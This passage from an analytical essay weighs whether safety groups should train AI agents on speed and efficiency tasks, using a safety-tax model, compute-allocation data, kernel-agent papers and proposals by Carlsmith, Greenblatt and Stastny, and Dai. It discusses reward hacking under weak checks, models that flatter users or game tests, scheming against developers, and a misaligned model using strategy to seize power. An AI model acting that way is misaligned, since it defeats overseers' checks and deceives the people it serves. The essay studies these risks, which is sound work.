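The formula also assumes that labour can replace computing to a moderate degree. Its elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other, is 1. At 0, adding more of one input would be useless without more of the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates the elasticity from data on four AI companies and gets two incompatible answers. It is 2.58 when computing is measured as total research compute, which means labour can easily replace computing, but −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from 0, when computing is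 measured as the number of experiments near the size of the largest models.

The difference matters greatly for a company with enough staff to prepare 300 large experiments a month but only enough GPUs to run 100. If large experiments are essential, doubling the productivity of its staff achieves nothing, while doubling the speed of its code lets it run 200. Skill transfer would then do little for capabilities and might favour safety, but product transfer would ease the limit on capabilities. If the higher estimate is right, the company could make progress with either kind of transfer. The paper doesn't settle which measure of computing is correct and warns that its data are unreliable.

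### The case against speeding up safety-relevant skills

Some safety researchers want to improve the AI skills that help safety research more than capabilities research. These are mostly conceptual skills, such as philosophical reasoning or forming sensible views on questions with no answer key. One objection is that capabilities researchers lack these skills too. Models that reason badly about messy questions choose both training and safety experiments badly, so a general improvement would help both fields.

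Narrow improvements may also spread to other abilities. Asking a model to think step by step, which seemed a simple way to get better answers, helped lead to today's reasoning models. In the experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone also improved programming. A method that makes a model better at philosophy might make it better at planning research of any kind.

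Faster AI progress also leaves less time for slower strategies to succeed, such as campaigning for a pause, researching ways to verify how countries use their chips, and raising money for a new line of alignment research. This is the $1/a$ term again, and no gain in research speed directly compensates for it.

A separate objection is that a lack of skill may not be the main obstacle. Before developers hand important safety research to a model, they need to know that it is trying to do the work well. A model that flatters its users or games its tests is a poor choice for research that nobody can check, however good it is at philosophy. The skill may come with general progress anyway, so work on making models trustworthy could be more valuable.

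If conceptual reasoning is easy to improve and also useful for capabilities, companies could probably use any large gains a small group made. Supporters sometimes reply that a small group can hardly affect a field in which companies invest billions, but this fits badly with the rest of their case.

### Whether the objections apply to efficiency skills

Making training faster is already capabilities work, so efficiency skills benefit capabilities directly. A company can use a better kernel in its next large training run, while a safety team may have no use for it. The objection about shared bottlenecks is therefore stronger for efficiency skills than for philosophy.

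Efficiency work may also keep its quick feedback for longer than other capabilities research. When agents can work for a month at a time, testing whether a new one is better may take a month too. A speed test avoids this delay because it holds the result fixed and measures only time or cost. Agents could keep improving efficiency quickly while research on their broader abilities slowed down.

However, the argument about small groups is more convincing for efficiency. AI companies have obvious reasons to make their own training cheaper, and they can measure every gain. An outside group that trains an agent to write kernels probably adds little to what the companies would do anyway, so its effect on $a$ may be tiny. It might still noticeably affect $b$ if safety teams couldn't otherwise get the agent or the code.

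Trust is also less of a problem, because a researcher can check a kernel without knowing what the agent was trying to do. But if the checks are weak, the training could produce another Hacker-Opus.

Efficiency skills contribute more to capabilities, which strengthens the case against differential acceleration, but they require less trust, which weakens it. The main uncertainty is how much any particular project adds to what companies already do.

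### Carlsmith's case for using AI labour

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts more weight on the danger of leaving AI labour unused. His *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable systems, which then help build even more capable ones. In the other, safe AI systems improve alignment, security and the ability to judge risks, which lets people safely use more capable systems. He wants the second loop to outpace or restrain the first.

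Carlsmith argues that AI labour will speed up capabilities by default. If safety research still depends on people, and nobody slows development down, AI could soon become too capable to control. In terms of the model, $a$ rises whatever safety researchers do, so they should try hard to raise $b$. He also wants AI to help with computer security, monitoring dangerous projects and designing better policies. If this worked, some of the preparation that now takes a fixed amount of calendar time would speed up too.

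Carlsmith sees a particular opportunity in a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet take control from people. Suppose governments and companies can agree to only one six-month pause. If AI makes safety research 3 times as fast during the sweet spot, pausing then produces 18 months' worth of research, compared with 6 months' worth from pausing before AI could help. Carlsmith doubts that the choice will be so simple. The sweet spot may not exist or may pass too quickly, and an earlier pause might give people practice that makes a later one easier.

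His argument supports using AI labour for safety work, which is different from training AI to be faster at efficiency tasks. One practical problem he lists is that AI may gain the skills needed for safety work much later than those needed to automate capabilities research. Training agents mainly on speed could widen that gap. He also mentions the worry that work meant to help safety will speed up capabilities.

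### How the cost of staying safe could change

Another way to state the problem is as a safety tax, the extra effort a developer must spend on safety to advance capabilities without unacceptable risk. Suppose it takes 20 hours of safety work for every 100 hours of capabilities work. If AI makes the two kinds of work $b$ and $a$ times as productive, the tax changes by a factor of $a/b$:

$$\text{new tax}=20\times\frac{a}{b}$$

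If $a$ is 1.3 and $b$ is 1.5, the figure falls to about 17 hours. If $b$ is 1.2, it rises to about 22. If agents made capabilities work 5 times as productive and safety work only 1.5 times as productive, it would rise to 67 hours. A company could still stay safe by moving people and GPUs to safety work, but it would have to give up much more capabilities work.

The tax probably won't change steadily. Early systems with roughly human abilities have limited ways to cause a catastrophe, and research still moves at close to a human pace, so neither safety nor capabilities research can get very far ahead. Much later, people may know reliable alignment methods, and very capable systems may be good at judging safety work. The most dangerous period could come in between, when AI is moderately better than people and can automate one field long before the other. Safety could get ahead, but capabilities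 research has clearer measures of success, which agents learn from more easily.

Greenblatt and Stastny are very uncertain about the size of their version of this tax, which they say could be negligible or could require 10 times as much effort as capabilities work. If AI also helps companies and governments to coordinate, it might make a high tax more manageable. So a small loss in $b/a$ today could matter little if it helped to produce better safety tools or agreements before the dangerous period. A small gain could also be unimportant if capabilities later advanced much faster than safety.

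### How companies divide computing power and staff

The effect on safety also depends on what companies do with the savings. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it then had to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune (2024), citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI never kept this promise and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned.

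According to Quartz, one source said OpenAI hadn't specified whether its promise meant 20% in each of four years or 5% a year. The promise was also for a share of the computing power the company had at the time. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year. If OpenAI's computing power grew at that rate, then a year later 20% of the original amount would be 6% of the total, and 5% would be 1.5%.

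daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* summarises a later investigation by the New Yorker and puts the team's actual share at 1–2%. This is a second-hand figure, but it allows a useful comparison. Suppose a company raises its safety team's share of computing power from 2% to 20%. With the illustrative exponents used earlier, safety research would go 2 times as fast. Capabilities research would keep 80% of the machines instead of 98% and would go 0.89 times as fast. That gives a $b/a$ of about 2.25 and leaves 13% more time for laws and negotiations. Doubling the speed of everyone's code gave a $b/a$ of 0.81 and less time.

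Changing the invented exponents would change the exact figures but not the direction of the results. Moving machines to safety research speeds it up and slows capabilities research, while faster code speeds up both. A team with 2% of the computing power would get 2% of the machine time that faster code frees, and its competitors inside the company would get the rest.

Companies publish too little to show how they now divide these resources between safety and capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and that total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Neither figure separates safety work from capabilities work. They found no data on how much companies spend running AI agents for research.

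### What companies could measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI research and the effects of that automation. They say it is unclear whether AI has raised productivity by different amounts in safety teams and other teams. Like Bowkis and colleagues, they suspect that safety is harder to measure, which could make it harder to speed up.

Several of Chan and colleagues' proposals would help to estimate $a$ and $b$. Companies could test agents on safety tasks and capabilities tasks separately, or ask staff on safety teams and pre-training teams how much AI helps them. Chan and colleagues consider these the easiest ways to compare the two fields. Controlled comparisons of people, AI and mixed teams would be more objective but take much more effort. They also suggest tracking the number of researchers and the distribution of computing power across research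 activities, which could show how much goes to safety if companies reported safety as a separate category.

The survey of research managers that Cunningham and colleagues suggest could also estimate the missing exponents. If the head of a safety team thinks that twice the computing power, with the same staff, would produce 1.4 times as much progress, the implied exponent is

$$\beta=\log_2 1.4\approx 0.49$$

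An answer of 1.1 would imply 0.14. The answers would be guesses by people who may want more GPUs, so it would be essential to ask capabilities teams the same question.

Even good figures for both fields would show the effect of AI as a whole, not just that of efficiency training. To isolate the effect of efficiency training, researchers could add capabilities tasks to the two-copy test. If the copy with that training did 10% better than the other on safety tasks and 30% better on capabilities tasks, the training would have improved its safety work but still shifted the balance towards capabilities.

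## Whether safety-minded groups should train agents on efficiency rewards

Training agents on efficiency rewards could help alignment research and still be a poor use of a safety group's time. A small non-profit or university team can manage only a few projects a year, so it has to weigh this one against its other options and consider how much of the work AI companies will do anyway.

### What companies already pay for

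Meta's advertising systems make hundreds of trillions of predictions a day. In *KernelEvolve* (2025), the company's engineers write that even small kernel improvements save millions of dollars in running costs. Their agent system cuts kernel development time from weeks to hours. The engineers list similar projects at Amazon, AMD and Cognition AI, the company behind *Kevin*.

Training tasks for kernels are also easy to make. *CUDA Agent*, a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, collected standard operations from two public code libraries, had a language model combine up to five of them at a time, and kept only problems whose reference code ran in 1 to 100 milliseconds. This produced 6,000 tasks, which anyone can download. Before training, ByteDance's model wrote kernels that ran on average at 0.69 times the speed of the PyTorch compiler's versions. After training, the average was 2.11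 times, compared with 1.46 times for Claude Opus 4.5.

Speed tasks are a small part of the large market for RL environments, which are sets of tasks with tools and a grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI companies and environment start-ups for the research organisation Epoch AI, and reported that contracts are often worth six or seven figures a quarter and that a single task usually costs $200 to $2,000. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Coding is still a major source of demand, and Prime Intellect's bounties for new environments include NanoGPT speedrun tasks.

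Barber and Denain cite an estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing power per task. If building each task costs another $1,000, a safety group with $1 million can afford about 290 tasks, a twentieth of the number that ByteDance and Tsinghua give away. A smaller model would cost less to train, but the group would still add very little to what companies are doing.

The counterfactual argument against efficiency training is that companies will train on speed gains anyway, and a safety group can use the resulting models. In their post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny similarly call work that makes AI more useful in general "not very leveraged" under most circumstances. A lack of efficiency skill visibly slows automated capabilities research and has quick feedback, and they expect companies to try hard to fix any problem with those two features.

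The argument is weaker if companies keep the skill to themselves. *CUDA Agent* reports that GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 consistently declined requests about CUDA, the language many GPU kernels are written in, during attempts to test them. But *Dr. Kernel* (2026) reports results for GPT-5 in Triton, another kernel language, so the refusals weren't universal.

A group without access could train an open model instead. On one part of KernelBench, 31.6% of the kernels from *Dr. Kernel*'s 14-billion-parameter model were at least 1.2 times as fast as the reference, against 28.6% for GPT-5 and 26.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a lead like this may not last, given how fast Claude has improved on Anthropic's training-code test. Asking the companies for access first would be cheaper.

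### If the addition is negligible

As supporters can point out, a safety group that adds almost nothing to the companies' work also does almost no harm on average, but the project still uses staff time. Suppose five people spend a year on it, or about 1,250 working days, and agents gain some engineering skill one working day earlier as a result. If the skill makes 1,000 safety researchers 20% more productive, the field gains 200 researcher-days. The project used about six times as many working days as it gained, even though the skill carried over fully to safety research.

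To be worth the effort, the project would have to bring the skill forward by more than six working days. But capabilities researchers would then get it that much earlier too, and the harm would no longer be negligible. So on these invented numbers, the project is either a waste of effort or large enough to matter to the balance between safety and capabilities. A group could avoid both problems only by building something that safety teams can use and companies mostly can't.

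The average also hides some unlikely but large effects. *CUDA Agent*'s first training run collapsed after 17 steps. The team traced this to how little CUDA code the model had seen in earlier training. They added a warm-up stage, and training then stayed stable for at least 150 steps. Any company can copy a published method like this one. A 1% chance of discovering something that saves every company six months is an expected acceleration of almost two days, far more than a few hundred extra tasks would cause.

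### Work that companies have less reason to do

Safety teams use some code that companies have little reason to optimize, such as the sparse autoencoder kernels that Gao and colleagues wrote. Speeding up this code doesn't require training an agent. *KernelEvolve* uses existing language models in a search that tests many versions of a kernel. It also gives the models a library of notes on Meta's own chips, which they had not seen in training. A safety team could write similar notes about its own tools.

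Meta's experience also suggests that writing a missing kernel can be a better task to choose than speeding up an existing one. Its models prepare data with more than 200 small operations, and if a chip lacks a kernel for even one, that step may have to move to other machines. For one model, running the preparation elsewhere raised the 99th-percentile delay from 61 to 97 milliseconds. An interpretability team might likewise gain more from adding an operation whose absence forces it to copy activations off the GPU than from a slightly faster matrix product.

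Some staff at safety organisations need to know how efficiency environments work, because they have to judge companies' claims or build environments of their own. Difficulty is one thing they would learn to set. If every attempt at a task fails, the model learns nothing, so Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, the chance of seeing any success in 64 attempts is

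$$1-0.98^{64}\approx 0.73$$

so more than a quarter of usable tasks would look impossible. Kernels are a cheap way to practise, since each attempt is quick to score. That would justify a few weeks of building environments, but not a programme of training agents on them.

Safety groups have a stronger reason to work on making environments harder to cheat, because badly checked rewards can produce a model like Hacker-Opus. Published environments still have gaps. *CUDA Agent* locks its test files, bans calls to PyTorch's ready-made operations and gives the agent no web search, but it checks each kernel on only five random inputs, a number *CUDA-L1* found inadequate. *LEAP* (2026), which trains models to write kernels from scratch, reports that an earlier CUDA benchmark let models raise their pass rates by calling existing operators.

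Companies want sound environments too. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important measure of quality. If a safety group repaired 1,000 faulty tasks, it could save a company up to $2.4 million in wasted computing power, which would help advance capabilities. The group would add more by studying what models learn from the cheating that checks miss, and by publishing attacks that let anyone test an environment. Companies have less reason to study whether a model that cheated on kernel tasks will later tamper with a safety test, because they mainly need to know that a high score means the model did the task.

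### Speed tasks as tests

A safety group could also use speed tasks to measure agents instead of training them. These tests are inexpensive to run, their results are hard to dispute, and they measure a skill that automated AI research needs. Low scores would be reassuring, because an agent that can't speed up a training run is unlikely to take over capabilities research. High scores are less informative. Claude Opus 5 scored well, but Anthropic judged it far from replacing its researchers. Current agents do very well on the simpler tasks, so a useful test now needs harder ones, such as a speedrun on an unfamiliar kind of model where nobody has published the tricks.

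The same task can serve as a test or as training material, and the start-ups mostly sell it for training. An employee of one told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to 1. Training on a benchmark also spoils it as a test. *CUDA Agent* points out that *CUDA-L1* trained and tested its model on the same KernelBench tasks, so the two papers' results aren't comparable. A group that wants to track research automation should therefore keep its tasks private and publish only the scores.

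Speed tests would be more informative alongside tests of judgment. If agents' speed-ups grew tenfold in a year while their agreement with experienced safety researchers on *TASTE* stayed at 60%, that would suggest AI was on course to automate capabilities research before it could do the harder parts of alignment.

### Agents for work that people can't easily check

Greenblatt and Stastny want the AI systems that eventually take over safety work to be as weak as the job allows, because they expect more capable systems to be more likely to scheme against their developers. The systems would need to handle messy conceptual work, anticipate safety problems, make good strategic decisions when feedback is poor, and judge evidence well. Greenblatt and Stastny doubt that commercial pressure alone will produce these skills. They warn that, by default, AI could specialise in AI development and a few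 profitable jobs, and become useful for key safety work only once it was extremely capable.

Researchers have proposed several ways to test for the skills alignment research needs. They could keep a field such as string theory out of a model's training data and see whether the model rediscovers known results. They could also give it real safety projects, narrower exam-style questions, or problems that safety organisations have studied without publishing the answers. To test whether good behaviour extends to work nobody can check, they would deliberately train a model with weaker supervision and shorter tasks, then measure how its performance changes as the work gets longer and harder to judge.

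The results are difficult to assess. If an AI system works 50 times as fast as a person, a one-month test covers about four years of human work. People might need months or years to decide whether a conceptual project was any good. Their judgment may also be wrong, so a model that does well on these tests may only have learned to reproduce human opinion.

Greenblatt and Stastny suggest training on tasks that need careful reasoning but have a clear score, such as forecasting, games in which players are unsure of the rules, and some kinds of research taste. They would also build environments close to real safety work and pay for expert grading. They also propose experiments to find which training transfers to the skills they want, so that developers can do more of it, and they think some of the useful training tasks may be surprising. Efficiency tasks could be among them, which is a good reason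 to run the two-copy test before anybody trains on such tasks at scale for the sake of safety.

### Conceptual reasoning

A team at Redwood Research has begun to measure some of these skills. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three benchmarks the team built with Anthropic. The largest contains 1,461 arguments against 560 written positions on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its ratings of the arguments and the experts' ratings. Scoring therefore doesn't require deciding who is right about the position itself.

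The second benchmark tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't rate a treaty as more likely to pass and succeed than to pass at all. The third has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, mostly about situations in which someone can predict the model's choice or the model interacts with near copies of itself.

The argument benchmark counts for 60% of the index and the others for 20% each. Because the human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues think even an ideal model would score only about 85 out of 100 on arguments. The highest realistic score on the index is therefore

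$$0.6\times 85+0.2\times 100+0.2\times 100=91$$

By 10 August 2026 Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6.

MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)*, a page for prospective members of the project, describes how the project aims to add to what companies would do anyway. Companies already train models in coding and some kinds of forecasting, so the team looks for beneficial skills that this training will miss or even damage, for example by making models flatter their users. Chi Nguyen, another member, described a plan to build a model that writes good critiques of arguments. Nguyen believes that conceptual research helps many areas of AI safety more than it helps capabilities, but this has not yet been measured.

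In the team's own results, scores on the index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect scores on the argument benchmark to start levelling off near their ceiling about a year after their August post. General progress may therefore supply much of this skill anyway. Cooper also rated nearly all the benchmark's arguments. Other experts mostly agreed on the ones they rated, but a model trained on these ratings could still learn one researcher's habits of thought.

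Better conceptual reasoning could also help capabilities research, or help a misaligned model plan. Its benefit to safety depends partly on how companies decide when to hand work over to models. If a company waits until its models reason well enough, training that improves their reasoning lets it use a weaker and perhaps safer model. If the handover date is fixed, the company uses the same model either way, and better reasoning makes that model more dangerous if it is misaligned.

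### Strategic competence and differential development

Wei Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* (2026) proposes making AI systems better at strategy instead. Systems that were good enough at it might recognise that letting AI build ever better AI is too dangerous for now, and help people arrange a pause. Dai had earlier hoped to improve AI's philosophical ability but thinks strategy may be easier, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and it builds on simpler planning skills that developers can already train. He would rather AI systems advise and persuade people than refuse to do capabilities research, since companies could probably train the refusals away.

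Dai himself notes that the plan could backfire, because a misaligned system with better strategy would be better at taking power. One commenter points out that many people already think building superintelligence now is unwise, but they lack the ability to coordinate the world. Another expects strategic skill to improve along with general capability, in which case special training would add little.

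Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes that governments limit the most dangerous skills in very large models while encouraging helpful ones, such as forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning and finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could pay for these with grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy tools that meet a set standard.

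Forethought most wants to limit AI skill at AI research and development, including machine learning engineering and chip design. Efficiency training teaches part of that skill, so on this view a safety group that used it would be developing what should be limited. The proposal has problems, and its author presents it as work in progress. A third party could adapt a permitted model to do forbidden work, and regulators would have to decide when help with engineering becomes automated research. A small group can't impose the limits, but it could start building the helpful tools without waiting for an international agreement.

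### Rewards for alignment results

Developers could also train agents directly on alignment outcomes. The software that Chen and colleagues released for repairing alignment failures could provide the reward. An agent would then practise alignment research itself instead of a skill that might carry over to it.

This practice would be slow. If RL compared 64 attempts at each task, and each attempt took up to half an hour of GPU time, one round on one task would take up to 32 GPU-hours. Kernel tasks produce results far sooner, which is a big part of why developers have so many of them.

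The larger problem is that companies often already want to fix the failures that are easiest to measure reliably. Customers notice when a model flatters them or obeys instructions hidden in a document. Greenblatt and Stastny see no comparable short-term pressure to prevent scheming, because a scheming model would look just as good to customers. Scheming is also much harder to measure. A safety group would therefore contribute most by developing trusted tests for neglected failures.

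### Comparing the options

For a safety group, more training on general speed tasks is the weakest of these options because there is strong evidence that others will do it anyway. Faster safety tools, private tests and research on learned cheating are more modest but safer choices. Training in conceptual or strategic skill might achieve much more, but the case for it rests almost entirely on argument. In the table, E marks entries based mainly on evidence, and A marks those based mainly on argument.

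| Option | Likely benefit to safety | Help to capabilities | What others would do anyway | Ease of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train agents on general speed tasks | Small (A) | Direct (E) | Nearly all of it (E) | Very easy (E) |
| Speed up safety tools with existing agents | Moderate where slow code limits a project (E) | Small (A) | Little (A) | Easy once people fix the quality required (E) |
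| Keep private speed tests | Earlier warning of automated research (A) | Small while the tasks stay private (A) | Some, since companies run their own (E) | Easy (E) |
| Find and study reward hacking | Moderate (E) | Some, through better training (A) | Most repairs, less of the study (repairs E, study A) | Hard (E) |
| Train conceptual reasoning | Possibly large (A) | Uncertain, perhaps considerable (A) | Some, as scores are already rising (E) | Hard, needs expert ratings (E) |
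| Train strategic competence | Possibly large, but harmful in a misaligned model (A) | Uncertain (A) | Disputed (A) | Hard (A) |
| Build forecasting, policy and bargaining tools | Moderate (A) | Some (A) | Some forecasting, less of the rest (A) | Easy for forecasts once events happen, otherwise hard (A) |
| Train on alignment outcomes | Moderate for well-understood failures (A) | Some, through more useful models (A) | Work on failures that customers notice (A) | Possible but slow (E) |
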